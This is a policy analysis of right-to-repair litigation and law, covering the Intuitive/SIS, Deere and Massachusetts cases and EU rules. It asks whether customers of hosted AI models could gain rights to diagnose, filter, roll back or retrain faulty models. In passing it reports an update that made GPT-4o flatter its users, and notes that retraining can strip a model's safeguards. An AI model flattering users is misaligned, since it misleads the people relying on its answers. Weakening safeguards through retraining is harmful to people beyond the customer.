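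Another company, Rebotix, found a way to reset the counter. Rebotix, which stood to profit from favorable results, tested a representative sample of EndoWrists through 29 uses and reported no loss of performance. It also found no significant wear in a smaller sample that it used more than 50 times.

Surgical Instrument Service (SIS), a family-run repair business, began offering the service to hospitals in June 2019. Rebotix reset the counters, and SIS inspected, refurbished and cleaned the instruments. The service cost 40% less than a new EndoWrist. About six hospitals used it over about six months. The instruments performed as expected, with no evidence of harm to patients, although a trial this small could easily miss a rare failure.

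Intuitive then wrote to the hospitals, warning that using an EndoWrist beyond its programmed limit was a material breach of contract and that the company might stop servicing their robots. All of SIS's customers gave up the repairs.

SIS sued in 2021, and the case went to trial in January 2025. The trial court changed its mind several times before deciding to tell the jury that SIS had to prove the four Kodak/Epic factors. SIS had offered no evidence on them, so it accepted judgment for Intuitive and appealed.

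On 13 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit reversed that judgment. The four factors help a court decide whether competition in the foremarket protects customers in the aftermarket. Intuitive had more than 99% of the foremarket, so there was hardly any competition to protect them. Even a hospital that knew all about the counter and could calculate the robot's lifetime cost perfectly had no real alternative to buy. Koh called it "logically incoherent" to ask about switching costs when customers have nothing to switch to. SIS therefore had an ordinary tying claim, like the one against IBM, and Koh noted that even Scalia's dissent in the Kodak case supported this.

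Intuitive also argued that SIS should lose because outsiders could have asked for approval. It had approved dozens of outside products and services for the robot before 2020 and had allowed two companies, including Rebotix, to sell modified EndoWrists. It also said that SIS and Rebotix never answered its request for clinical proof that their service was safe. SIS replied that the approved products were things like detergents and instrument trays, and that the two EndoWrist approvals came years later, in settlements with companies that had sued. Intuitive's president testified that it had no established process for approving outside EndoWrist repairs before November 2022. The court held that a reasonable jury could conclude from this evidence that any prospect of approval was "illusory", but could also conclude the opposite.

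The case has gone back to the trial court, where SIS still has to prove that Intuitive's restrictions harmed competition. The appeals court expressly took no position on whether the restrictions were good for patients, because neither side had raised that question on appeal.

### The case against Deere

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US antitrust law, and five states sued Deere in January 2025. Paul, Weiss, a law firm that also represents Intuitive, summarises the complaint in *FTC Settles Right to Repair Monopolization Case Against Deere*. According to the complaint, only Deere could make software capable of every repair on its machines, and it gave the full version, Service ADVISOR, only to its dealers. Farmers and independent mechanics could get a weaker version that couldn't reprogram a machine's electronic control units.

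The FTC alleged that this gave Deere a monopoly over repairs that needed the full tool. Farmers paid more and struggled to get timely repairs during planting and harvest, and dealers also got work that any mechanic could have done. According to the complaint, Deere's internal documents described the restrictions as a way to sell more parts.

Deere called the lawsuit baseless and argued that it couldn't monopolize repairs that its independently owned dealers perform, according to *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* (Raza, 2026). John Deere (2025) had also pointed to the tools it already offered customers, which could clear fault codes, take readings and perform limited calibrations.

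Judge Iain Johnston let the government's case against Deere proceed in June 2025. He asked whether Deere could control prices or exclude competitors, and reasoned that it could by deciding who received the software. He also applied the Kodak decision more generously to plaintiffs than the Ninth Circuit does. Even farmers who knew about the restrictions when they bought their tractors may not have understood how much trouble the restrictions would cause over the life of the machine. This was an early ruling on the government's allegations, and no court went on to decide whether they were true.

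### What Deere agreed to do

Deere, the FTC and the states settled on 8 July 2026, without Deere admitting it had broken the law. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), filed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, requires Deere to offer owners and independent repairers tools equivalent to those its dealers have, on "fair and reasonable terms".

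The order lists seven factors for judging whether a price is fair, including what dealers pay, what the tool costs Deere, what other manufacturers charge and what farmers can afford. It gives no formula for combining them. Freshfields' *FTC's John Deere Settlement Signals Scrutiny of Aftermarket Repair Restrictions* (2026) expects the FTC's monitoring of this flexible standard to be a key issue.

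The required tools must let owners and independents calibrate equipment, replace control units and install Deere's software on them. The tools must also disable and reset electronic locks, immobilizers and other security functions when a repair requires it. Otherwise a farmer could fit the right part and still have a tractor that won't run, much like the owner of the Ford pickup with the new brake module. But the order doesn't require Deere to give up its intellectual property or any information it keeps entirely within the company. A mechanic can therefore install Deere's correction to a software fault, but the order doesn't provide the source code needed to write a different one.

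Deere must also share future repair tools once more than half of its US dealer locations have access to them. Ferguson (2026) explains in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* that a tool this widely available has passed the experimental stage and is likely to affect competition. Deere could in theory avoid sharing a new tool by limiting it to 49% of its locations, but it would then be withholding the tool from most of its own network. If Deere passes the halfway mark and does not plan to give outsiders an equivalent tool, it has ten days to explain why to the FTC and the states.

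Access to some of the functions depends on later dates:

| Date in the order | What owners and independent repairers should get |
|---|---|
| Date of the order | Every required function without a later date |
| 1 August 2026 | Software installation on certain older planters and air seeders |
| 90 days after an unnamed engine supplier approves | Several diagnostic and repair functions for that supplier's engines |
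| 31 December 2026 | Machine health alerts, fluid sampling, notices of product improvements, the rest of Deere's troubleshooting solutions, and the ability to diagnose and reprogram machines offline |

The ability to work offline could speed up repairs considerably, because a tractor may break down in a field without a good internet connection.

Deere has to tell its dealers not to retaliate against customers who do their own repairs. It must report to the FTC and the states every 60 days until the rollout is complete, and once a year for ten years. The reports have to cover new tools, complaints, and the price of each licence and how Deere set it. The required contents don't include repair times, so the reports may not show whether farmers get their machines back sooner.

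### Court approval and the rollout

The FTC's order becomes binding only when Judge Johnston signs it. The FTC still listed the case as pending in late July 2026, and it isn't clear whether Johnston has signed since. Deere promised to comply in the meantime. But the deadlines for compliance reports and letters telling owners about their rights run from the day the judge enters the order, so a late signature would delay both.

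*John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a September WIRED article reporting that Deere's newer repair software, Operations Center PRO Service, had only about a thousand daily users a year after launch, by Deere's count. The reporter thought Deere was struggling to interest customers in the service or even make them aware of it. Daily use is a poor measure of success, though, because most farmers need repair software only when something breaks, and several of the required functions weren't due until the end of the year.

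Farmers had brought their own lawsuits against Deere in 2022. In a separate class settlement of those suits, Deere agreed to pay $99 million and provide repair tools for ten years. The farmers' lawyers, quoted in DTN Progressive Farmer's *Deere Settles Repair Lawsuit for $99M* (2026), said they settled partly because their appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, had never set a standard for defining the primary market in this kind of case. They said the farmers could have spent years on appeals and ended up with nothing.

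Johnston gave the class settlement preliminary approval in May. After the FTC reached its own agreement, the farmers' lawyers and Deere added a clause requiring everyone to interpret the two lists of repair tools the same way. Johnston gave the amended version preliminary approval in August and will consider final approval on 19 January 2027, according to Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026).

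A court document that Tsai cites at second hand estimates that the fund would return between 26% and 53% of what farmers overpaid, compared with 5% to 15% in a typical case. This implies total overcharges of roughly $190 million to $380 million. *John Deere Settlement* (2026), by the campaign group Farm Action, is more critical. Lawyers' fees could take up to $45 million and litigation expenses another $6 million. That would leave $48 million before administrative costs, or an average of $240 each if all of the estimated 200,000-plus members claimed. The fund would be divided according to hours of dealer labour, so a farmer whose combine stood idle for a week awaiting a one-hour repair would receive nothing extra for the wait.

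Jared Wilson, a Missouri farmer and former lead plaintiff, objects to the settlement. He examined the claims records of 13 farms in six states and reported missing invoices, duplicates and repairs dated after the farmers had sold the machines (Martin, *Farmer Seeks Delay in John Deere Settlement Deadlines*, 2026). Wilson asked the court to suspend its deadlines while someone checked the records, but the judge refused (DTN Progressive Farmer, *Judge Denies Farm Challenge to $99M John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement*, 7 December 2026).

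### Analysis: could an AI customer use these cases?

None of these cases involved repairing an AI model, so applying them to an AI vendor takes some guesswork. When the FTC announced the Deere settlement, Daniel Guarnera, the head of its competition bureau, promised to keep fighting "anticompetitive restrictions on American consumers' right to repair". Freshfields advises any company that limits access to repair tools, diagnostics or software to be ready to justify those limits. Both statements are broad enough to include AI, though neither mentions it.

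A customer who sued the vendor of a general-purpose model probably couldn't show that the vendor had power in the foremarket, because the vendor has several strong rivals. In the Ninth Circuit, the customer would then have to prove all four Kodak/Epic factors. Many such cases could end up in that circuit because it includes California, where several leading AI vendors have their headquarters.

A more specialised product might be closer to Intuitive's robot. Suppose one company supplies records software to nearly all the hospitals in a country, and only its own AI tool can write summaries inside that software. A court could treat the records software as the foremarket and the AI tool as the aftermarket, and a hospital could then skip the four factors. The Ninth Circuit didn't say how large a share of the foremarket is enough, only that Intuitive's 99% would meet any threshold.

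The first factor, whether customers knew about the restriction, would usually favour the vendor. Anyone who subscribes to a hosted model can see from the start that the vendor keeps the weights. A customer would have a better argument if the vendor changed the terms later, for example by withdrawing a fine-tuning service the customer relied on to correct the model.

On the second factor, customers might point out that they can't compare vendors' repair times before buying. The vendor would reply that the subscription price is public and usually covers corrections, so there is no hidden repair bill. Customers could answer that unrepaired failures are part of the real cost. Johnston's reasoning that farmers may have known of a restriction without understanding its consequences supports the customers. But the second factor is about pricing, and it is uncertain whether the Ninth Circuit would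 extend it to delay.

Among the vendor's customers, a hospital with a thoroughly tested diagnostic tool could probably prove switching costs, but a shop with a simple chatbot probably couldn't, so it would be hard for the two to bring a case together.

A customer who claimed tying would also have to show that fixing a model is a separate product from the model itself. Kodak's customers had been hiring independent firms to repair their copiers, so it was plausible to treat repair as a separate product. No independent firms repair the weights of a hosted model, so a court might well decide that the customer had bought one continuing service. Filters and monitoring tools are easier to treat as separate products, since other companies already sell them.

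The last and perhaps largest obstacle is that US law seldom requires even a monopolist to share its property with competitors. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court described an earlier ruling against a ski company as at or near the limit of liability for refusing to deal. That company had stopped selling a joint ticket that it had long offered with a smaller competitor. By that standard, a vendor has a strong defence if it has never given outsiders its weights, and a weaker one if it opened its model to independent repairers and later shut them out.

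SIS avoided this obstacle because it didn't need Intuitive's help. Rebotix could already reset the counter, and Intuitive's contracts and letters stopped hospitals from using the service. The FTC's case was harder in this respect because independent mechanics needed Deere's software. Johnston declined to make the FTC say at that early stage whether its theory was tying, refusal to deal or something else, and the case settled with the question unresolved.

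An AI customer would therefore be most likely to win by asking that the vendor not interfere with outside fixes. A dominant vendor might sell its own filter for its model's answers and forbid customers to use another company's. That would look a lot like Intuitive's ban on outside repairs, especially if the vendor promised to consider exceptions but had no process for approving them. The vendor could still argue that outside filters were unsafe. A customer that demanded the weights, so that an independent repairer could retrain the model, would be far less likely to succeed.

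Even a strong case would do little for someone waiting for a particular fix. SIS is back in the trial court seven years after Intuitive's letters. A vendor would probably have replaced the faulty model several times before a court ruled, so any benefit would go mostly to later customers, or come from vendors changing their terms to avoid being sued.

It would also be hard to design a court order that helped customers of a hosted model. The Deere settlement could require equal treatment because Deere already gave its dealers a complete repair tool, which set a clear standard for what others should get. An AI vendor that lets nobody outside the company change its model could meet an equal-treatment requirement by continuing to refuse everyone. The requirement would help more if the vendor gave selected integrators early versions, detailed logs or direct contact with its engineers. A court could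 then order the vendor to offer other repairers the same help on fair terms, which would at least let them diagnose failures and test the vendor's fixes sooner.

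## Do security and safety justify exclusive control of fixes?

Security and safety are good reasons to limit some kinds of outside repair, but manufacturers have seldom shown that these reasons justify excluding outsiders entirely. The case for limits is strongest when many parties could send commands to many machines remotely. That concern is more serious with AI, because one change can reach millions of people and nobody can recall a leaked model.

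### The vendors' arguments

In 2024 the US Copyright Office considered letting repairers bypass the digital locks on commercial and industrial equipment. The proposal covered ice cream machines as well as the computers that run banks, hospitals and government offices. Cisco, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, IBM and three trade groups met with the Office to oppose it, and the Consumer Technology Association's *Summary of Ex Parte Meeting with the Copyright Office* (2024) sets out their case.

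The companies were mainly concerned about attackers. When one of these computers starts, a security chip checks that the hardware is genuine. The computer then uses signatures made with secret keys to check the first software to run, and then the operating system. An attacker who replaced that first software could keep access to the machine even after the owner switched it off and reinstalled everything else. The companies argued that giving outside repairers the signing keys would break this chain of checks. They also feared that repairers would bypass locks and leave them open, and that attackers would then look for those machines.

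Another argument is that untested changes can injure people. A repairer may not know what else depends on the part or program they alter, such as the brakes in a car. Intuitive made a version of this argument when it defended the limit on its surgical instruments by saying it protected patients. The technology companies added that large computer systems are so interconnected that a change to one could have "massive ripple effects" on others.

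Manufacturers also want to protect their secrets. The technology companies license their software and sometimes charge for updates, so a repairer who gets past the lock could copy the software or add features the customer would otherwise have to buy.

Finally, responsibility becomes unclear when several parties alter a product. If the manufacturer, the hospital and an independent firm have all changed a scanner and it then fails, each can blame the others. Slides on the Oregon Legislature's website list "liability and reputational harm" among the manufacturers' justifications that the FTC examined.

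All these fears are reasonable, but the companies gave the Copyright Office little evidence that outside repair had caused such harm. They cited the CrowdStrike outage and an attack on XZ, a widely used open-source program. CrowdStrike itself sent out the update that caused the outage, and the XZ attacker had become one of the program's official maintainers. The companies also said that independent firms already do well servicing this kind of equipment, which weakens the argument that outside repair is too dangerous to allow. The proposal would only have protected repairers from copyright liability and wouldn't have required anyone to hand over signing keys.

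The Copyright Office recommended a new exemption only for equipment that prepares food in shops and restaurants, according to Mondaq's *Final Rule on DMCA Grants Circumvention Exemptions*. The technology companies therefore got what they wanted, but security may not have been the reason, because they had also argued that their customers had no trouble getting repairs.

### What US regulators made of the evidence

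*Nixing the Fix*, the FTC's 2021 report to Congress, examined repair restrictions more broadly and found "scant evidence" for manufacturers' justifications. The FTC based its findings mainly on comments and research submitted around its July 2019 workshop. Manufacturers were invited to contribute and had good reason to submit their best evidence, but it didn't persuade the agency. That weakens their justifications but doesn't show that outside repair is safe. The FDA's earlier review of medical device servicing had left much the same question open.

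Faegre Drinker's *Unlocking the Right to Repair* (2026), a law firm's survey of the field, notes that the FTC acknowledged the significance of intellectual property but found many other justifications less persuasive. State legislatures have since disagreed about how far to protect trade secrets. Minnesota exempts tools and parts if disclosing them would expose trade secrets or compromise cybersecurity. Maryland's law on powered wheelchairs requires a manufacturer to reveal even a trade secret if the repair can't be finished without it. Maryland's rule is narrower than it sounds, because a mechanic can usually replace a part without knowing how the manufacturer designed it.

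Medical device makers have cited security in opposing the copyright exemption for repairing their products. Two of their trade groups said the exemption conflicted directly with government policy on cybersecurity, according to Kerwin, a lawyer for independent servicers. But the FDA told the Copyright Office that it did not believe the exemption would "necessarily and materially jeopardize" the devices' safety and effectiveness, DOTmed reported. The FDA repeated this position in *Proposed Renewal of 17 U.S.C. 1201 Exemption* (2024).

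The FDA's wording allows that some repairs could create a security risk, but it still weakens the manufacturers' argument, which relied on the FDA's own policy. A federal appeals court has also rejected two industry groups' challenge to the exemption, ruling that copying software to repair a medical device is fair use (reported in Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software*). The question remains open because the Copyright Office has decided to examine this exemption afresh, the only repair exemption it is treating this way.

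### The EU ruling on security gateways

Fiat Chrysler had good reason to worry about attacks on its cars. In 2015 it recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States after researchers took control of a moving Jeep through its internet-connected entertainment system. It later put secure gateways in its cars. Independent mechanics in Europe then had to register, log in to a server the company designated, and pay for diagnostic tools linked to that server.

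Carglass, which repairs windscreens, and the workshop chain ATU sued the group's Italian company, FCA Italy. They argued that these conditions had no basis in EU law and made it harder to compete with authorized repairers. According to Loyens & Loeff's *European Court of Justice rules on access to vehicle data*, FCA replied that the conditions were necessary for cybersecurity and cited UN Regulation 155, a set of vehicle security rules.

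The EU Court of Justice sided with the repairers on 5 October 2023. Morgan Lewis' *European Court of Justice Facilitates Access to Vehicle Data* (2023) explains that manufacturers must let independent repairers read data from a car's diagnostic port and send commands through it. Manufacturers may not add restrictions beyond those in the EU regulation on approving vehicles for sale.

The court was deciding who may set the conditions, so the ruling doesn't show that gateways are useless against attackers. EU legislators could still require a security check by writing it into the rules. Morgan Lewis sees a potential tension between sharing data and the manufacturers' duty to build secure cars. When the case returned to Germany, FCA's successor Stellantis argued that the EU court had overlooked important legal points. The Cologne court still banned the conditions in May 2024, according to Osborne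 Clarke's *Cologne Regional Court decides* (2024), an account by the repairers' lawyers.

How far security justifies restricting access remains unsettled. Massimo Brunamonti, writing for an Italian trade fair, reported that the European Commission had dropped plans for a separate law on vehicle data and intended to clarify the security rules for diagnostic ports within the existing regulation. In the United States, Wiens and colleagues want legislators to end the use of secure gateways for regular repairs. Manufacturers could still protect functions that an ordinary repair doesn't need.

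### The dispute in Massachusetts

Massachusetts went further than the EU court when it required wireless access. In November 2020, 74% of voters there approved a law requiring cars that transmit data to have a standardized, open platform that owners and independent shops can use for repairs. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, sued that year. It argued that no such platform existed and that carmakers couldn't obey the state law without breaking federal safety law.

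The federal road safety regulator initially agreed. On 13 June 2023, NHTSA (2023) wrote to 22 carmakers that federal law overrode the Massachusetts law. It argued that because the platform had to accept commands as well as supply data, an attacker could use it to interfere with steering, acceleration or braking, perhaps in many cars at once. The danger was plausible, but NHTSA cited no attack that had come through repair access. Its examples were two recalls from 2015, including the one that followed the Jeep demonstration, which had exploited a security flaw in the manufacturer's own system.

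Ten weeks later the regulator accepted a compromise. NHTSA (2023) told the state's lawyers that carmakers could give repairers wireless access from close to the car, for instance by Bluetooth. It said this would greatly reduce the risk of an attack on many cars, so federal law would not prevent it. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2023) confirmed the same day that short-range access was one way to comply. NHTSA added that it didn't regard any type of repairer, whether manufacturer, dealer, independent shop or owner, as "necessarily" a greater cybersecurity concern than another.

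NHTSA still objected to remote control of many vehicles, but it no longer treated that as a reason to refuse all wireless repair access. Both NHTSA and the EU court eventually accepted access for someone beside the car. An independent mechanic with short-range access could do the repair once the car was in the shop, but couldn't read a fault code from afar and order the part in advance. The Auto Care Association (2023), which speaks for independent repair businesses, rejected Bluetooth because, it said, Bluetooth didn't create the level playing field voters expected. The Office of Rep. Auchincloss (2023), a Massachusetts congressman, complained in a letter that NHTSA let manufacturers keep remote access while treating similar access for independents as a risk.

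Giving more companies remote access to cars can increase the risk of a break-in even if all of them are equally careful, but the number of cars each company can reach matters more. Suppose each company has a 1% chance of a serious break-in every year. If one company can reach all the cars, attackers have a 1% chance of getting in. If 100 companies can each reach all the cars, the chance that at least one suffers a break-in is about 63%. But if each of the 100 can reach only its own customers' cars, 1% of the total, a typical break-in exposes only that 1%. The average number of cars exposed is then the same as with one company, and a disaster affecting every car is far less likely.

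In February 2025 Judge Denise Casper dismissed the carmakers' lawsuit. Law360's *Alliance for Automotive Innovation v. Andrea Joy Campbell* (2025) reports that she did so because she read the state law narrowly and found no clear conflict with federal law. The Alliance said the ruling would "introduce potential security risks to our customers and their vehicles" (WBUR, 2025).

The carmakers fared better at the appeals court in February 2026. The state had argued that they could comply by switching off their cars' wireless systems, as two manufacturers had already done. But those systems can call for help after a crash and deliver some recall repairs, and NHTSA had warned both sides against disabling them. Bigelow (2026) reported in *First Circuit Appears Skeptical About Aspects of Mass. Data Law* that one judge was "troubled" by the state's answer. The court suggested mediation, but the state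 refused, expecting it to be unproductive and slow. Bigelow and Wilson (2026) reported in *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision* that the appeal was still undecided in late August. The carmakers' most effective argument so far has been that a safe open platform doesn't exist yet, and in 2023 both NHTSA and the state accepted that building one would take time.

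### What is different about AI?

The case for secrecy is much stronger for AI weights than for repair manuals. A mechanic can't use a tractor's manual to produce tractors, but somebody with a model's weights has the product itself and can run it, sell it or strip out its safeguards. A vendor also can't cancel a stolen copy of a model the way a manufacturer can cancel a stolen repair login. But this argument doesn't extend to everything a vendor keeps private. For example, a log can show a customer which version of a model gave a bad answer without helping them obtain the model.

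Retraining a model is also less predictable than replacing a part. Arif and colleagues showed in 2025 that training intended to make a model safer in one respect could undo an earlier safety fix. A customer who trains a model to stop refusing legitimate medical questions might similarly make it more willing to answer dangerous ones, and someone with bad intentions could do this deliberately.

Vendors run the same risk when they retrain their own models, as OpenAI did with the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. Vendors probably have better safety tests than most customers and more experience interpreting the results. But a skilled outsider can also retrain a model safely. Microsoft's own tests suggest that its retraining made DeepSeek R1 safer. The danger of retraining is a good reason to repeat the safety tests afterwards, whoever did the work.

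Responsibility for a failure after a repair may be easier to sort out for AI than for machines. Investigators can run the same question through the original model and the altered one a few thousand times each and compare how often they fail, whereas they can't return a worn pump to its condition before a repair. They need both versions of the model, along with the instructions and filters that the deployer was using. If the vendor has deleted the old version, the parties can't use this test to settle who is at fault.

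### One update for everyone

The best safety argument for central control is that a vendor can correct a hosted model for all users at once, while flawed copies of an open-weight model stay in use until each owner replaces them. If a model starts giving instructions for a dangerous weapon, being able to stop every copy the same day is a big advantage.

When a vendor can update every copy of its software, one faulty update can break them all. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on its customers' computers, sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows machines. It withdrew the update within hours, but computers that kept crashing often couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

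The update that caused the outage came from the vendor through its official channel, so exclusive control did not prevent it. The Consumer Technology Association and its allies nonetheless cited the outage as a warning against letting more parties change software. That warning would apply if every repairer could send updates to every customer, but an independent repairer working on one customer's system couldn't have caused an outage on that scale.

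A bad update to a hosted model is usually easier to reverse, because a rollback doesn't involve the customers' machines. But a rollback wouldn't correct the errors that a faulty dictation model had already put into patients' records.

Vendors can reduce this danger by giving an update to a small group first, but everyone else then waits longer for the fix. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flaw harms one user in 10,000 each day and a bad update would harm one in 100. A vendor could release the fix to 1% of users, watch them for a day and then release it to the rest. If a day is enough to spot a bad update, waiting prevents more harm than it causes when more than 1% of the vendor's updates are bad. If the flaw harms one user in 1,000 each day, that threshold rises to 10%. Urgent fixes therefore justify less waiting, even though a hurried fix may be more likely to go wrong. A small trial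 may also miss rare faults, or faults that affect only a group of users it didn't include.

### Between full access and none

Giving deployers some control needn't mean giving them the weights. The table compares five arrangements with the vendors' four arguments.

| Arrangement | Attackers | Untested changes | Secrecy | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better logs | Stolen logs could expose private conversations | Doesn't apply | Weak, if logs leave out the vendor's methods | Logs make it clearer |
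| Adjustable filters | Applies if customers can remove protections against serious misuse | Applies to each customer's own settings | Weak | Applies if nobody records the settings |
| Right to roll back | Strong if the old version has a known security hole | Weak, since people have already used the old version | Doesn't apply | Applies if the customer refuses a safety fix |
| Supervised further training | Applies if a customer tries to train away safeguards | Strong | Weak, since the vendor keeps the weights | Strong |
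| Accredited repairers | Strong if they can reach many customers | Applies, though less with proper tests | Strong if they hold the weights | Applies unless a contract settles it |

Better logs are the easiest of the five to justify. If a log recorded the model's version, the instructions it received and which filters it triggered, a hospital could often tell whether a failure began with an update. The vendor could limit each customer to logs of its own use, so that a theft wouldn't expose every customer. The car industry has considered a similar system, described in a presentation on the Maine Legislature's website, in which manufacturers hold repair data on their own servers and pass it to authorized repairers. This keeps outsiders away from the car's controls, but it lets the manufacturer decide how quickly and completely to share the data.

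The security argument for vendor control of filters applies mostly to loosening them. A clinic that blocks all diet advice creates little danger for anyone outside the clinic, although a clumsy filter could also block a warning that a patient needs. Turning off a safeguard against weapon-making could endanger people far beyond the customer who did it. A vendor could reasonably let customers add restrictions immediately but require approval to remove certain protections.

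A right to roll back would help most after an update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter users. The vendor has a good reason to refuse a rollback if the old version lets attackers read private data. But the vendor might be tempted to call every update a security update, so the right would be more useful if the vendor had to explain each refusal. Keeping old versions running costs money, so a vendor could fairly limit how long they stay available.

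Further training under the vendor's supervision would let a customer correct a fault that filters can't catch. It would work like the fine-tuning services that some vendors already sell, with the vendor testing each private version and keeping the weights. The tests matter because further training could still weaken the model's safeguards. But they could also delay fixes if a hospital's repair has to wait months behind the vendor's other work.

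Accredited repairers could serve customers who lack the staff to use any of these options. NASTF vets locksmiths who need anti-theft codes, which is a precedent for trusting outsiders with sensitive access. For a hosted model, the repairer could work on one customer's private version inside the vendor's systems, without receiving a copy of the weights. Attackers might still target repairers, so the vendor should restrict each repairer's access to that repairer's own customers and log every change.

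Whoever grants the accreditation could also use it to keep competitors out, as the repair firm SIS accused Intuitive of doing. Accreditation would be harder to misuse if an independent body applied the same published standards to everyone, including the vendor's partners. That body would need access to the vendor's safety tests, which vendors may want to keep secret so that nobody can train a model just to pass them.

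## Which laws and contract terms would speed up correction?

Customers of a hosted model would probably gain most from two contract terms: a right to return to an earlier version, and a payment from the vendor that grows with each day a fix is late. Existing laws offer them less, because US repair laws mostly cover machines and the EU's firmest deadlines are for reporting a failure rather than for fixing it.

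### What US repair laws cover

Thirteen US states had enacted repair laws by July 2026, according to Faegre Drinker. Nine cover consumer electronics, four cover wheelchairs or other mobility devices, two cover cars, and only Colorado covers farm equipment. None has a law specifically for AI software.

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1121* (2024), one of the broadest electronics repair laws, has required manufacturers since January 2026 to give owners and independent repairers manuals, parts, tools and embedded software. It applies only to "a hardware product" that depends on digital electronics, so it almost certainly doesn't cover a subscription to a hosted model.

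Colorado's right-to-repair law could help correct some failures in AI built into a device. If an office camera uses AI to find whoever is speaking and its software becomes corrupted, the law should help a repairer reinstall the manufacturer's version. The law is much less useful if that version is itself at fault, because it doesn't require anyone to hand over source code. It also exempts cars and software made for medical settings, where a faulty AI system is most likely to injure someone.

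Another exemption lets a manufacturer withhold a diagnostic tool that it uses only for free remote diagnosis and shares with no outside business. This would suit AI vendors well, because the vendor of a hosted model already investigates most failures on its own servers, usually without charge.

Colorado requires manufacturers to deliver software and tools to independent repairers as promptly as they deliver them to authorized ones. The Deere order also uses dealers' access as its standard. Equal treatment stops a manufacturer from giving its own network a head start, but if that network waits six months for a correction, the manufacturer can make everyone else wait six months too.

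Kansas and Texas let a manufacturer offer a refund or replacement instead of repair materials. A similar rule for AI could let a vendor refund a subscription and leave a hospital without a tool its staff rely on.

Courts have had little chance to interpret Colorado's electronics law. Waste Dive reported that Acme Revival, an online repair business, had filed three lawsuits and believed it was the first Colorado company to sue under the law. It accuses three manufacturers of failing or refusing to supply what it needed: Toast (restaurant payment terminals), Owl Labs (meeting cameras) and Blackmagic Design (digital film equipment). Acme says owners sent it hundreds of requests to repair Toast devices. The complaint, as quoted in Techdirt's *Colorado Sees First Lawsuit Under ‘Right To Repair’ Law* (2026), describes mostly physical faults, such as failed batteries and damaged touchscreens, so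 the cases are unlikely to settle much about AI.

Acme is also an awkward advocate for independent repair. The Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Phil Weiser sues to protect consumers* (2025) accused it of defrauding dozens of customers, charging poorly disclosed storage fees of $25 a day and returning some devices still broken or with new faults. Those accusations don't affect whether the three manufacturers broke the law, but they show why a right of access needs some check on the repairers who use it. Colorado's electronics law requires repairers only to tell customers that they aren't authorized and whether they use other companies' parts.

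*Right to Repair Legislation* (2026), from the campaign group the Repair Association, describes a model bill for state legislatures that no longer excludes vehicles or medical equipment. Under such a law, a hospital could demand repair materials for a scanner with built-in AI. The bill covers commercially available products that depend on digital electronics, but it isn't clear that a model running on the vendor's servers would count.

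### What would a right to repair AI include?

The best-known call for a right to repair AI comes from Rumman Chowdhury, cofounder of Humane Intelligence, an organisation that tests AI systems. In her TED talk *Your right to repair AI systems* (2024), she drew on farmers' fight to repair their own tractors. She proposed that everyone should be able to report problems with AI, patch it or even retrain it for their own purposes.

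Reporting, patching and retraining require very different access. To report a problem, a person needs only a working channel and someone at the vendor who reads the reports. Patching a hosted model requires somewhere to apply the patch, such as a filter on the model's answers. To retrain a model, the customer needs either the weights or a training service on the vendor's servers. A right to the service would be much easier to defend on security grounds than a right to the weights.

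Some people use "right to repair" more loosely. At a technology camp panel called *The Symbiotic Right to Repair an Algorithm*, Schlosser, Raskin and colleagues asked how people might repair relationships of trust with algorithms and gain a meaningful voice in AI development. Legislators couldn't turn those goals directly into a duty to supply a particular tool or file.

Of Chowdhury's three powers, patching would probably speed up correction most, because far more deployers can build a filter than retrain a model.

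### Europe's deadlines

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any flaw that attackers are actively using. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, sets out the timetable. The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days after a correction becomes available for a flaw, or a month after the 72-hour notification for an incident.

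None of these deadlines limits how long the correction may take. A manufacturer that needs a year to write a patch can meet them all, because the 14 days begin only when the patch is ready. According to Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026), reporting may still increase the pressure to fix flaws. Ordinary software vendors seem to fix flaws faster when the flaws are made public, but these reports go to authorities through a confidential system, so manufacturers should face less reputational pressure.

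The duty to repair starts later, on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to address flaws "without delay" for as long as they support the product, as *Handle and remediate vulnerabilities throughout the support period* explains. How quickly they must act depends on the risk, with no fixed number of days. Where technically possible, they must also supply security updates separately from new features. That should make fixes quicker to install, since customers who only want the security fix won't have to test new features as well.

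Many hosted models may fall outside the act. DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act the fine line between SaaS and digital products* (2026) says that services used purely over the internet may be excluded, although the act covers remote processing that is essential to a product. Sorena, summarising the European Commission's draft guidance of March 2026, says another company's general-purpose online service normally doesn't count as part of the manufacturer's product. A company that sells a talking doll might therefore have to report an attack on the doll, while the vendor of the hosted model that generates its speech might have no duty under the act to fix the model. The act also covers only cybersecurity, so it wouldn't help a patient whose record contains an invented diagnosis.

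The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring repair. A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The act sets no specific deadline for this, but a national authority that finds a breach can order a correction within at most 15 working days. Providers must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within ten days if someone has died and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

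The AI Act also shortens people's exposure to a failure while they wait for the fix. A deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system is dangerous must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. A hospital that depends on the system may be reluctant to suspend it.

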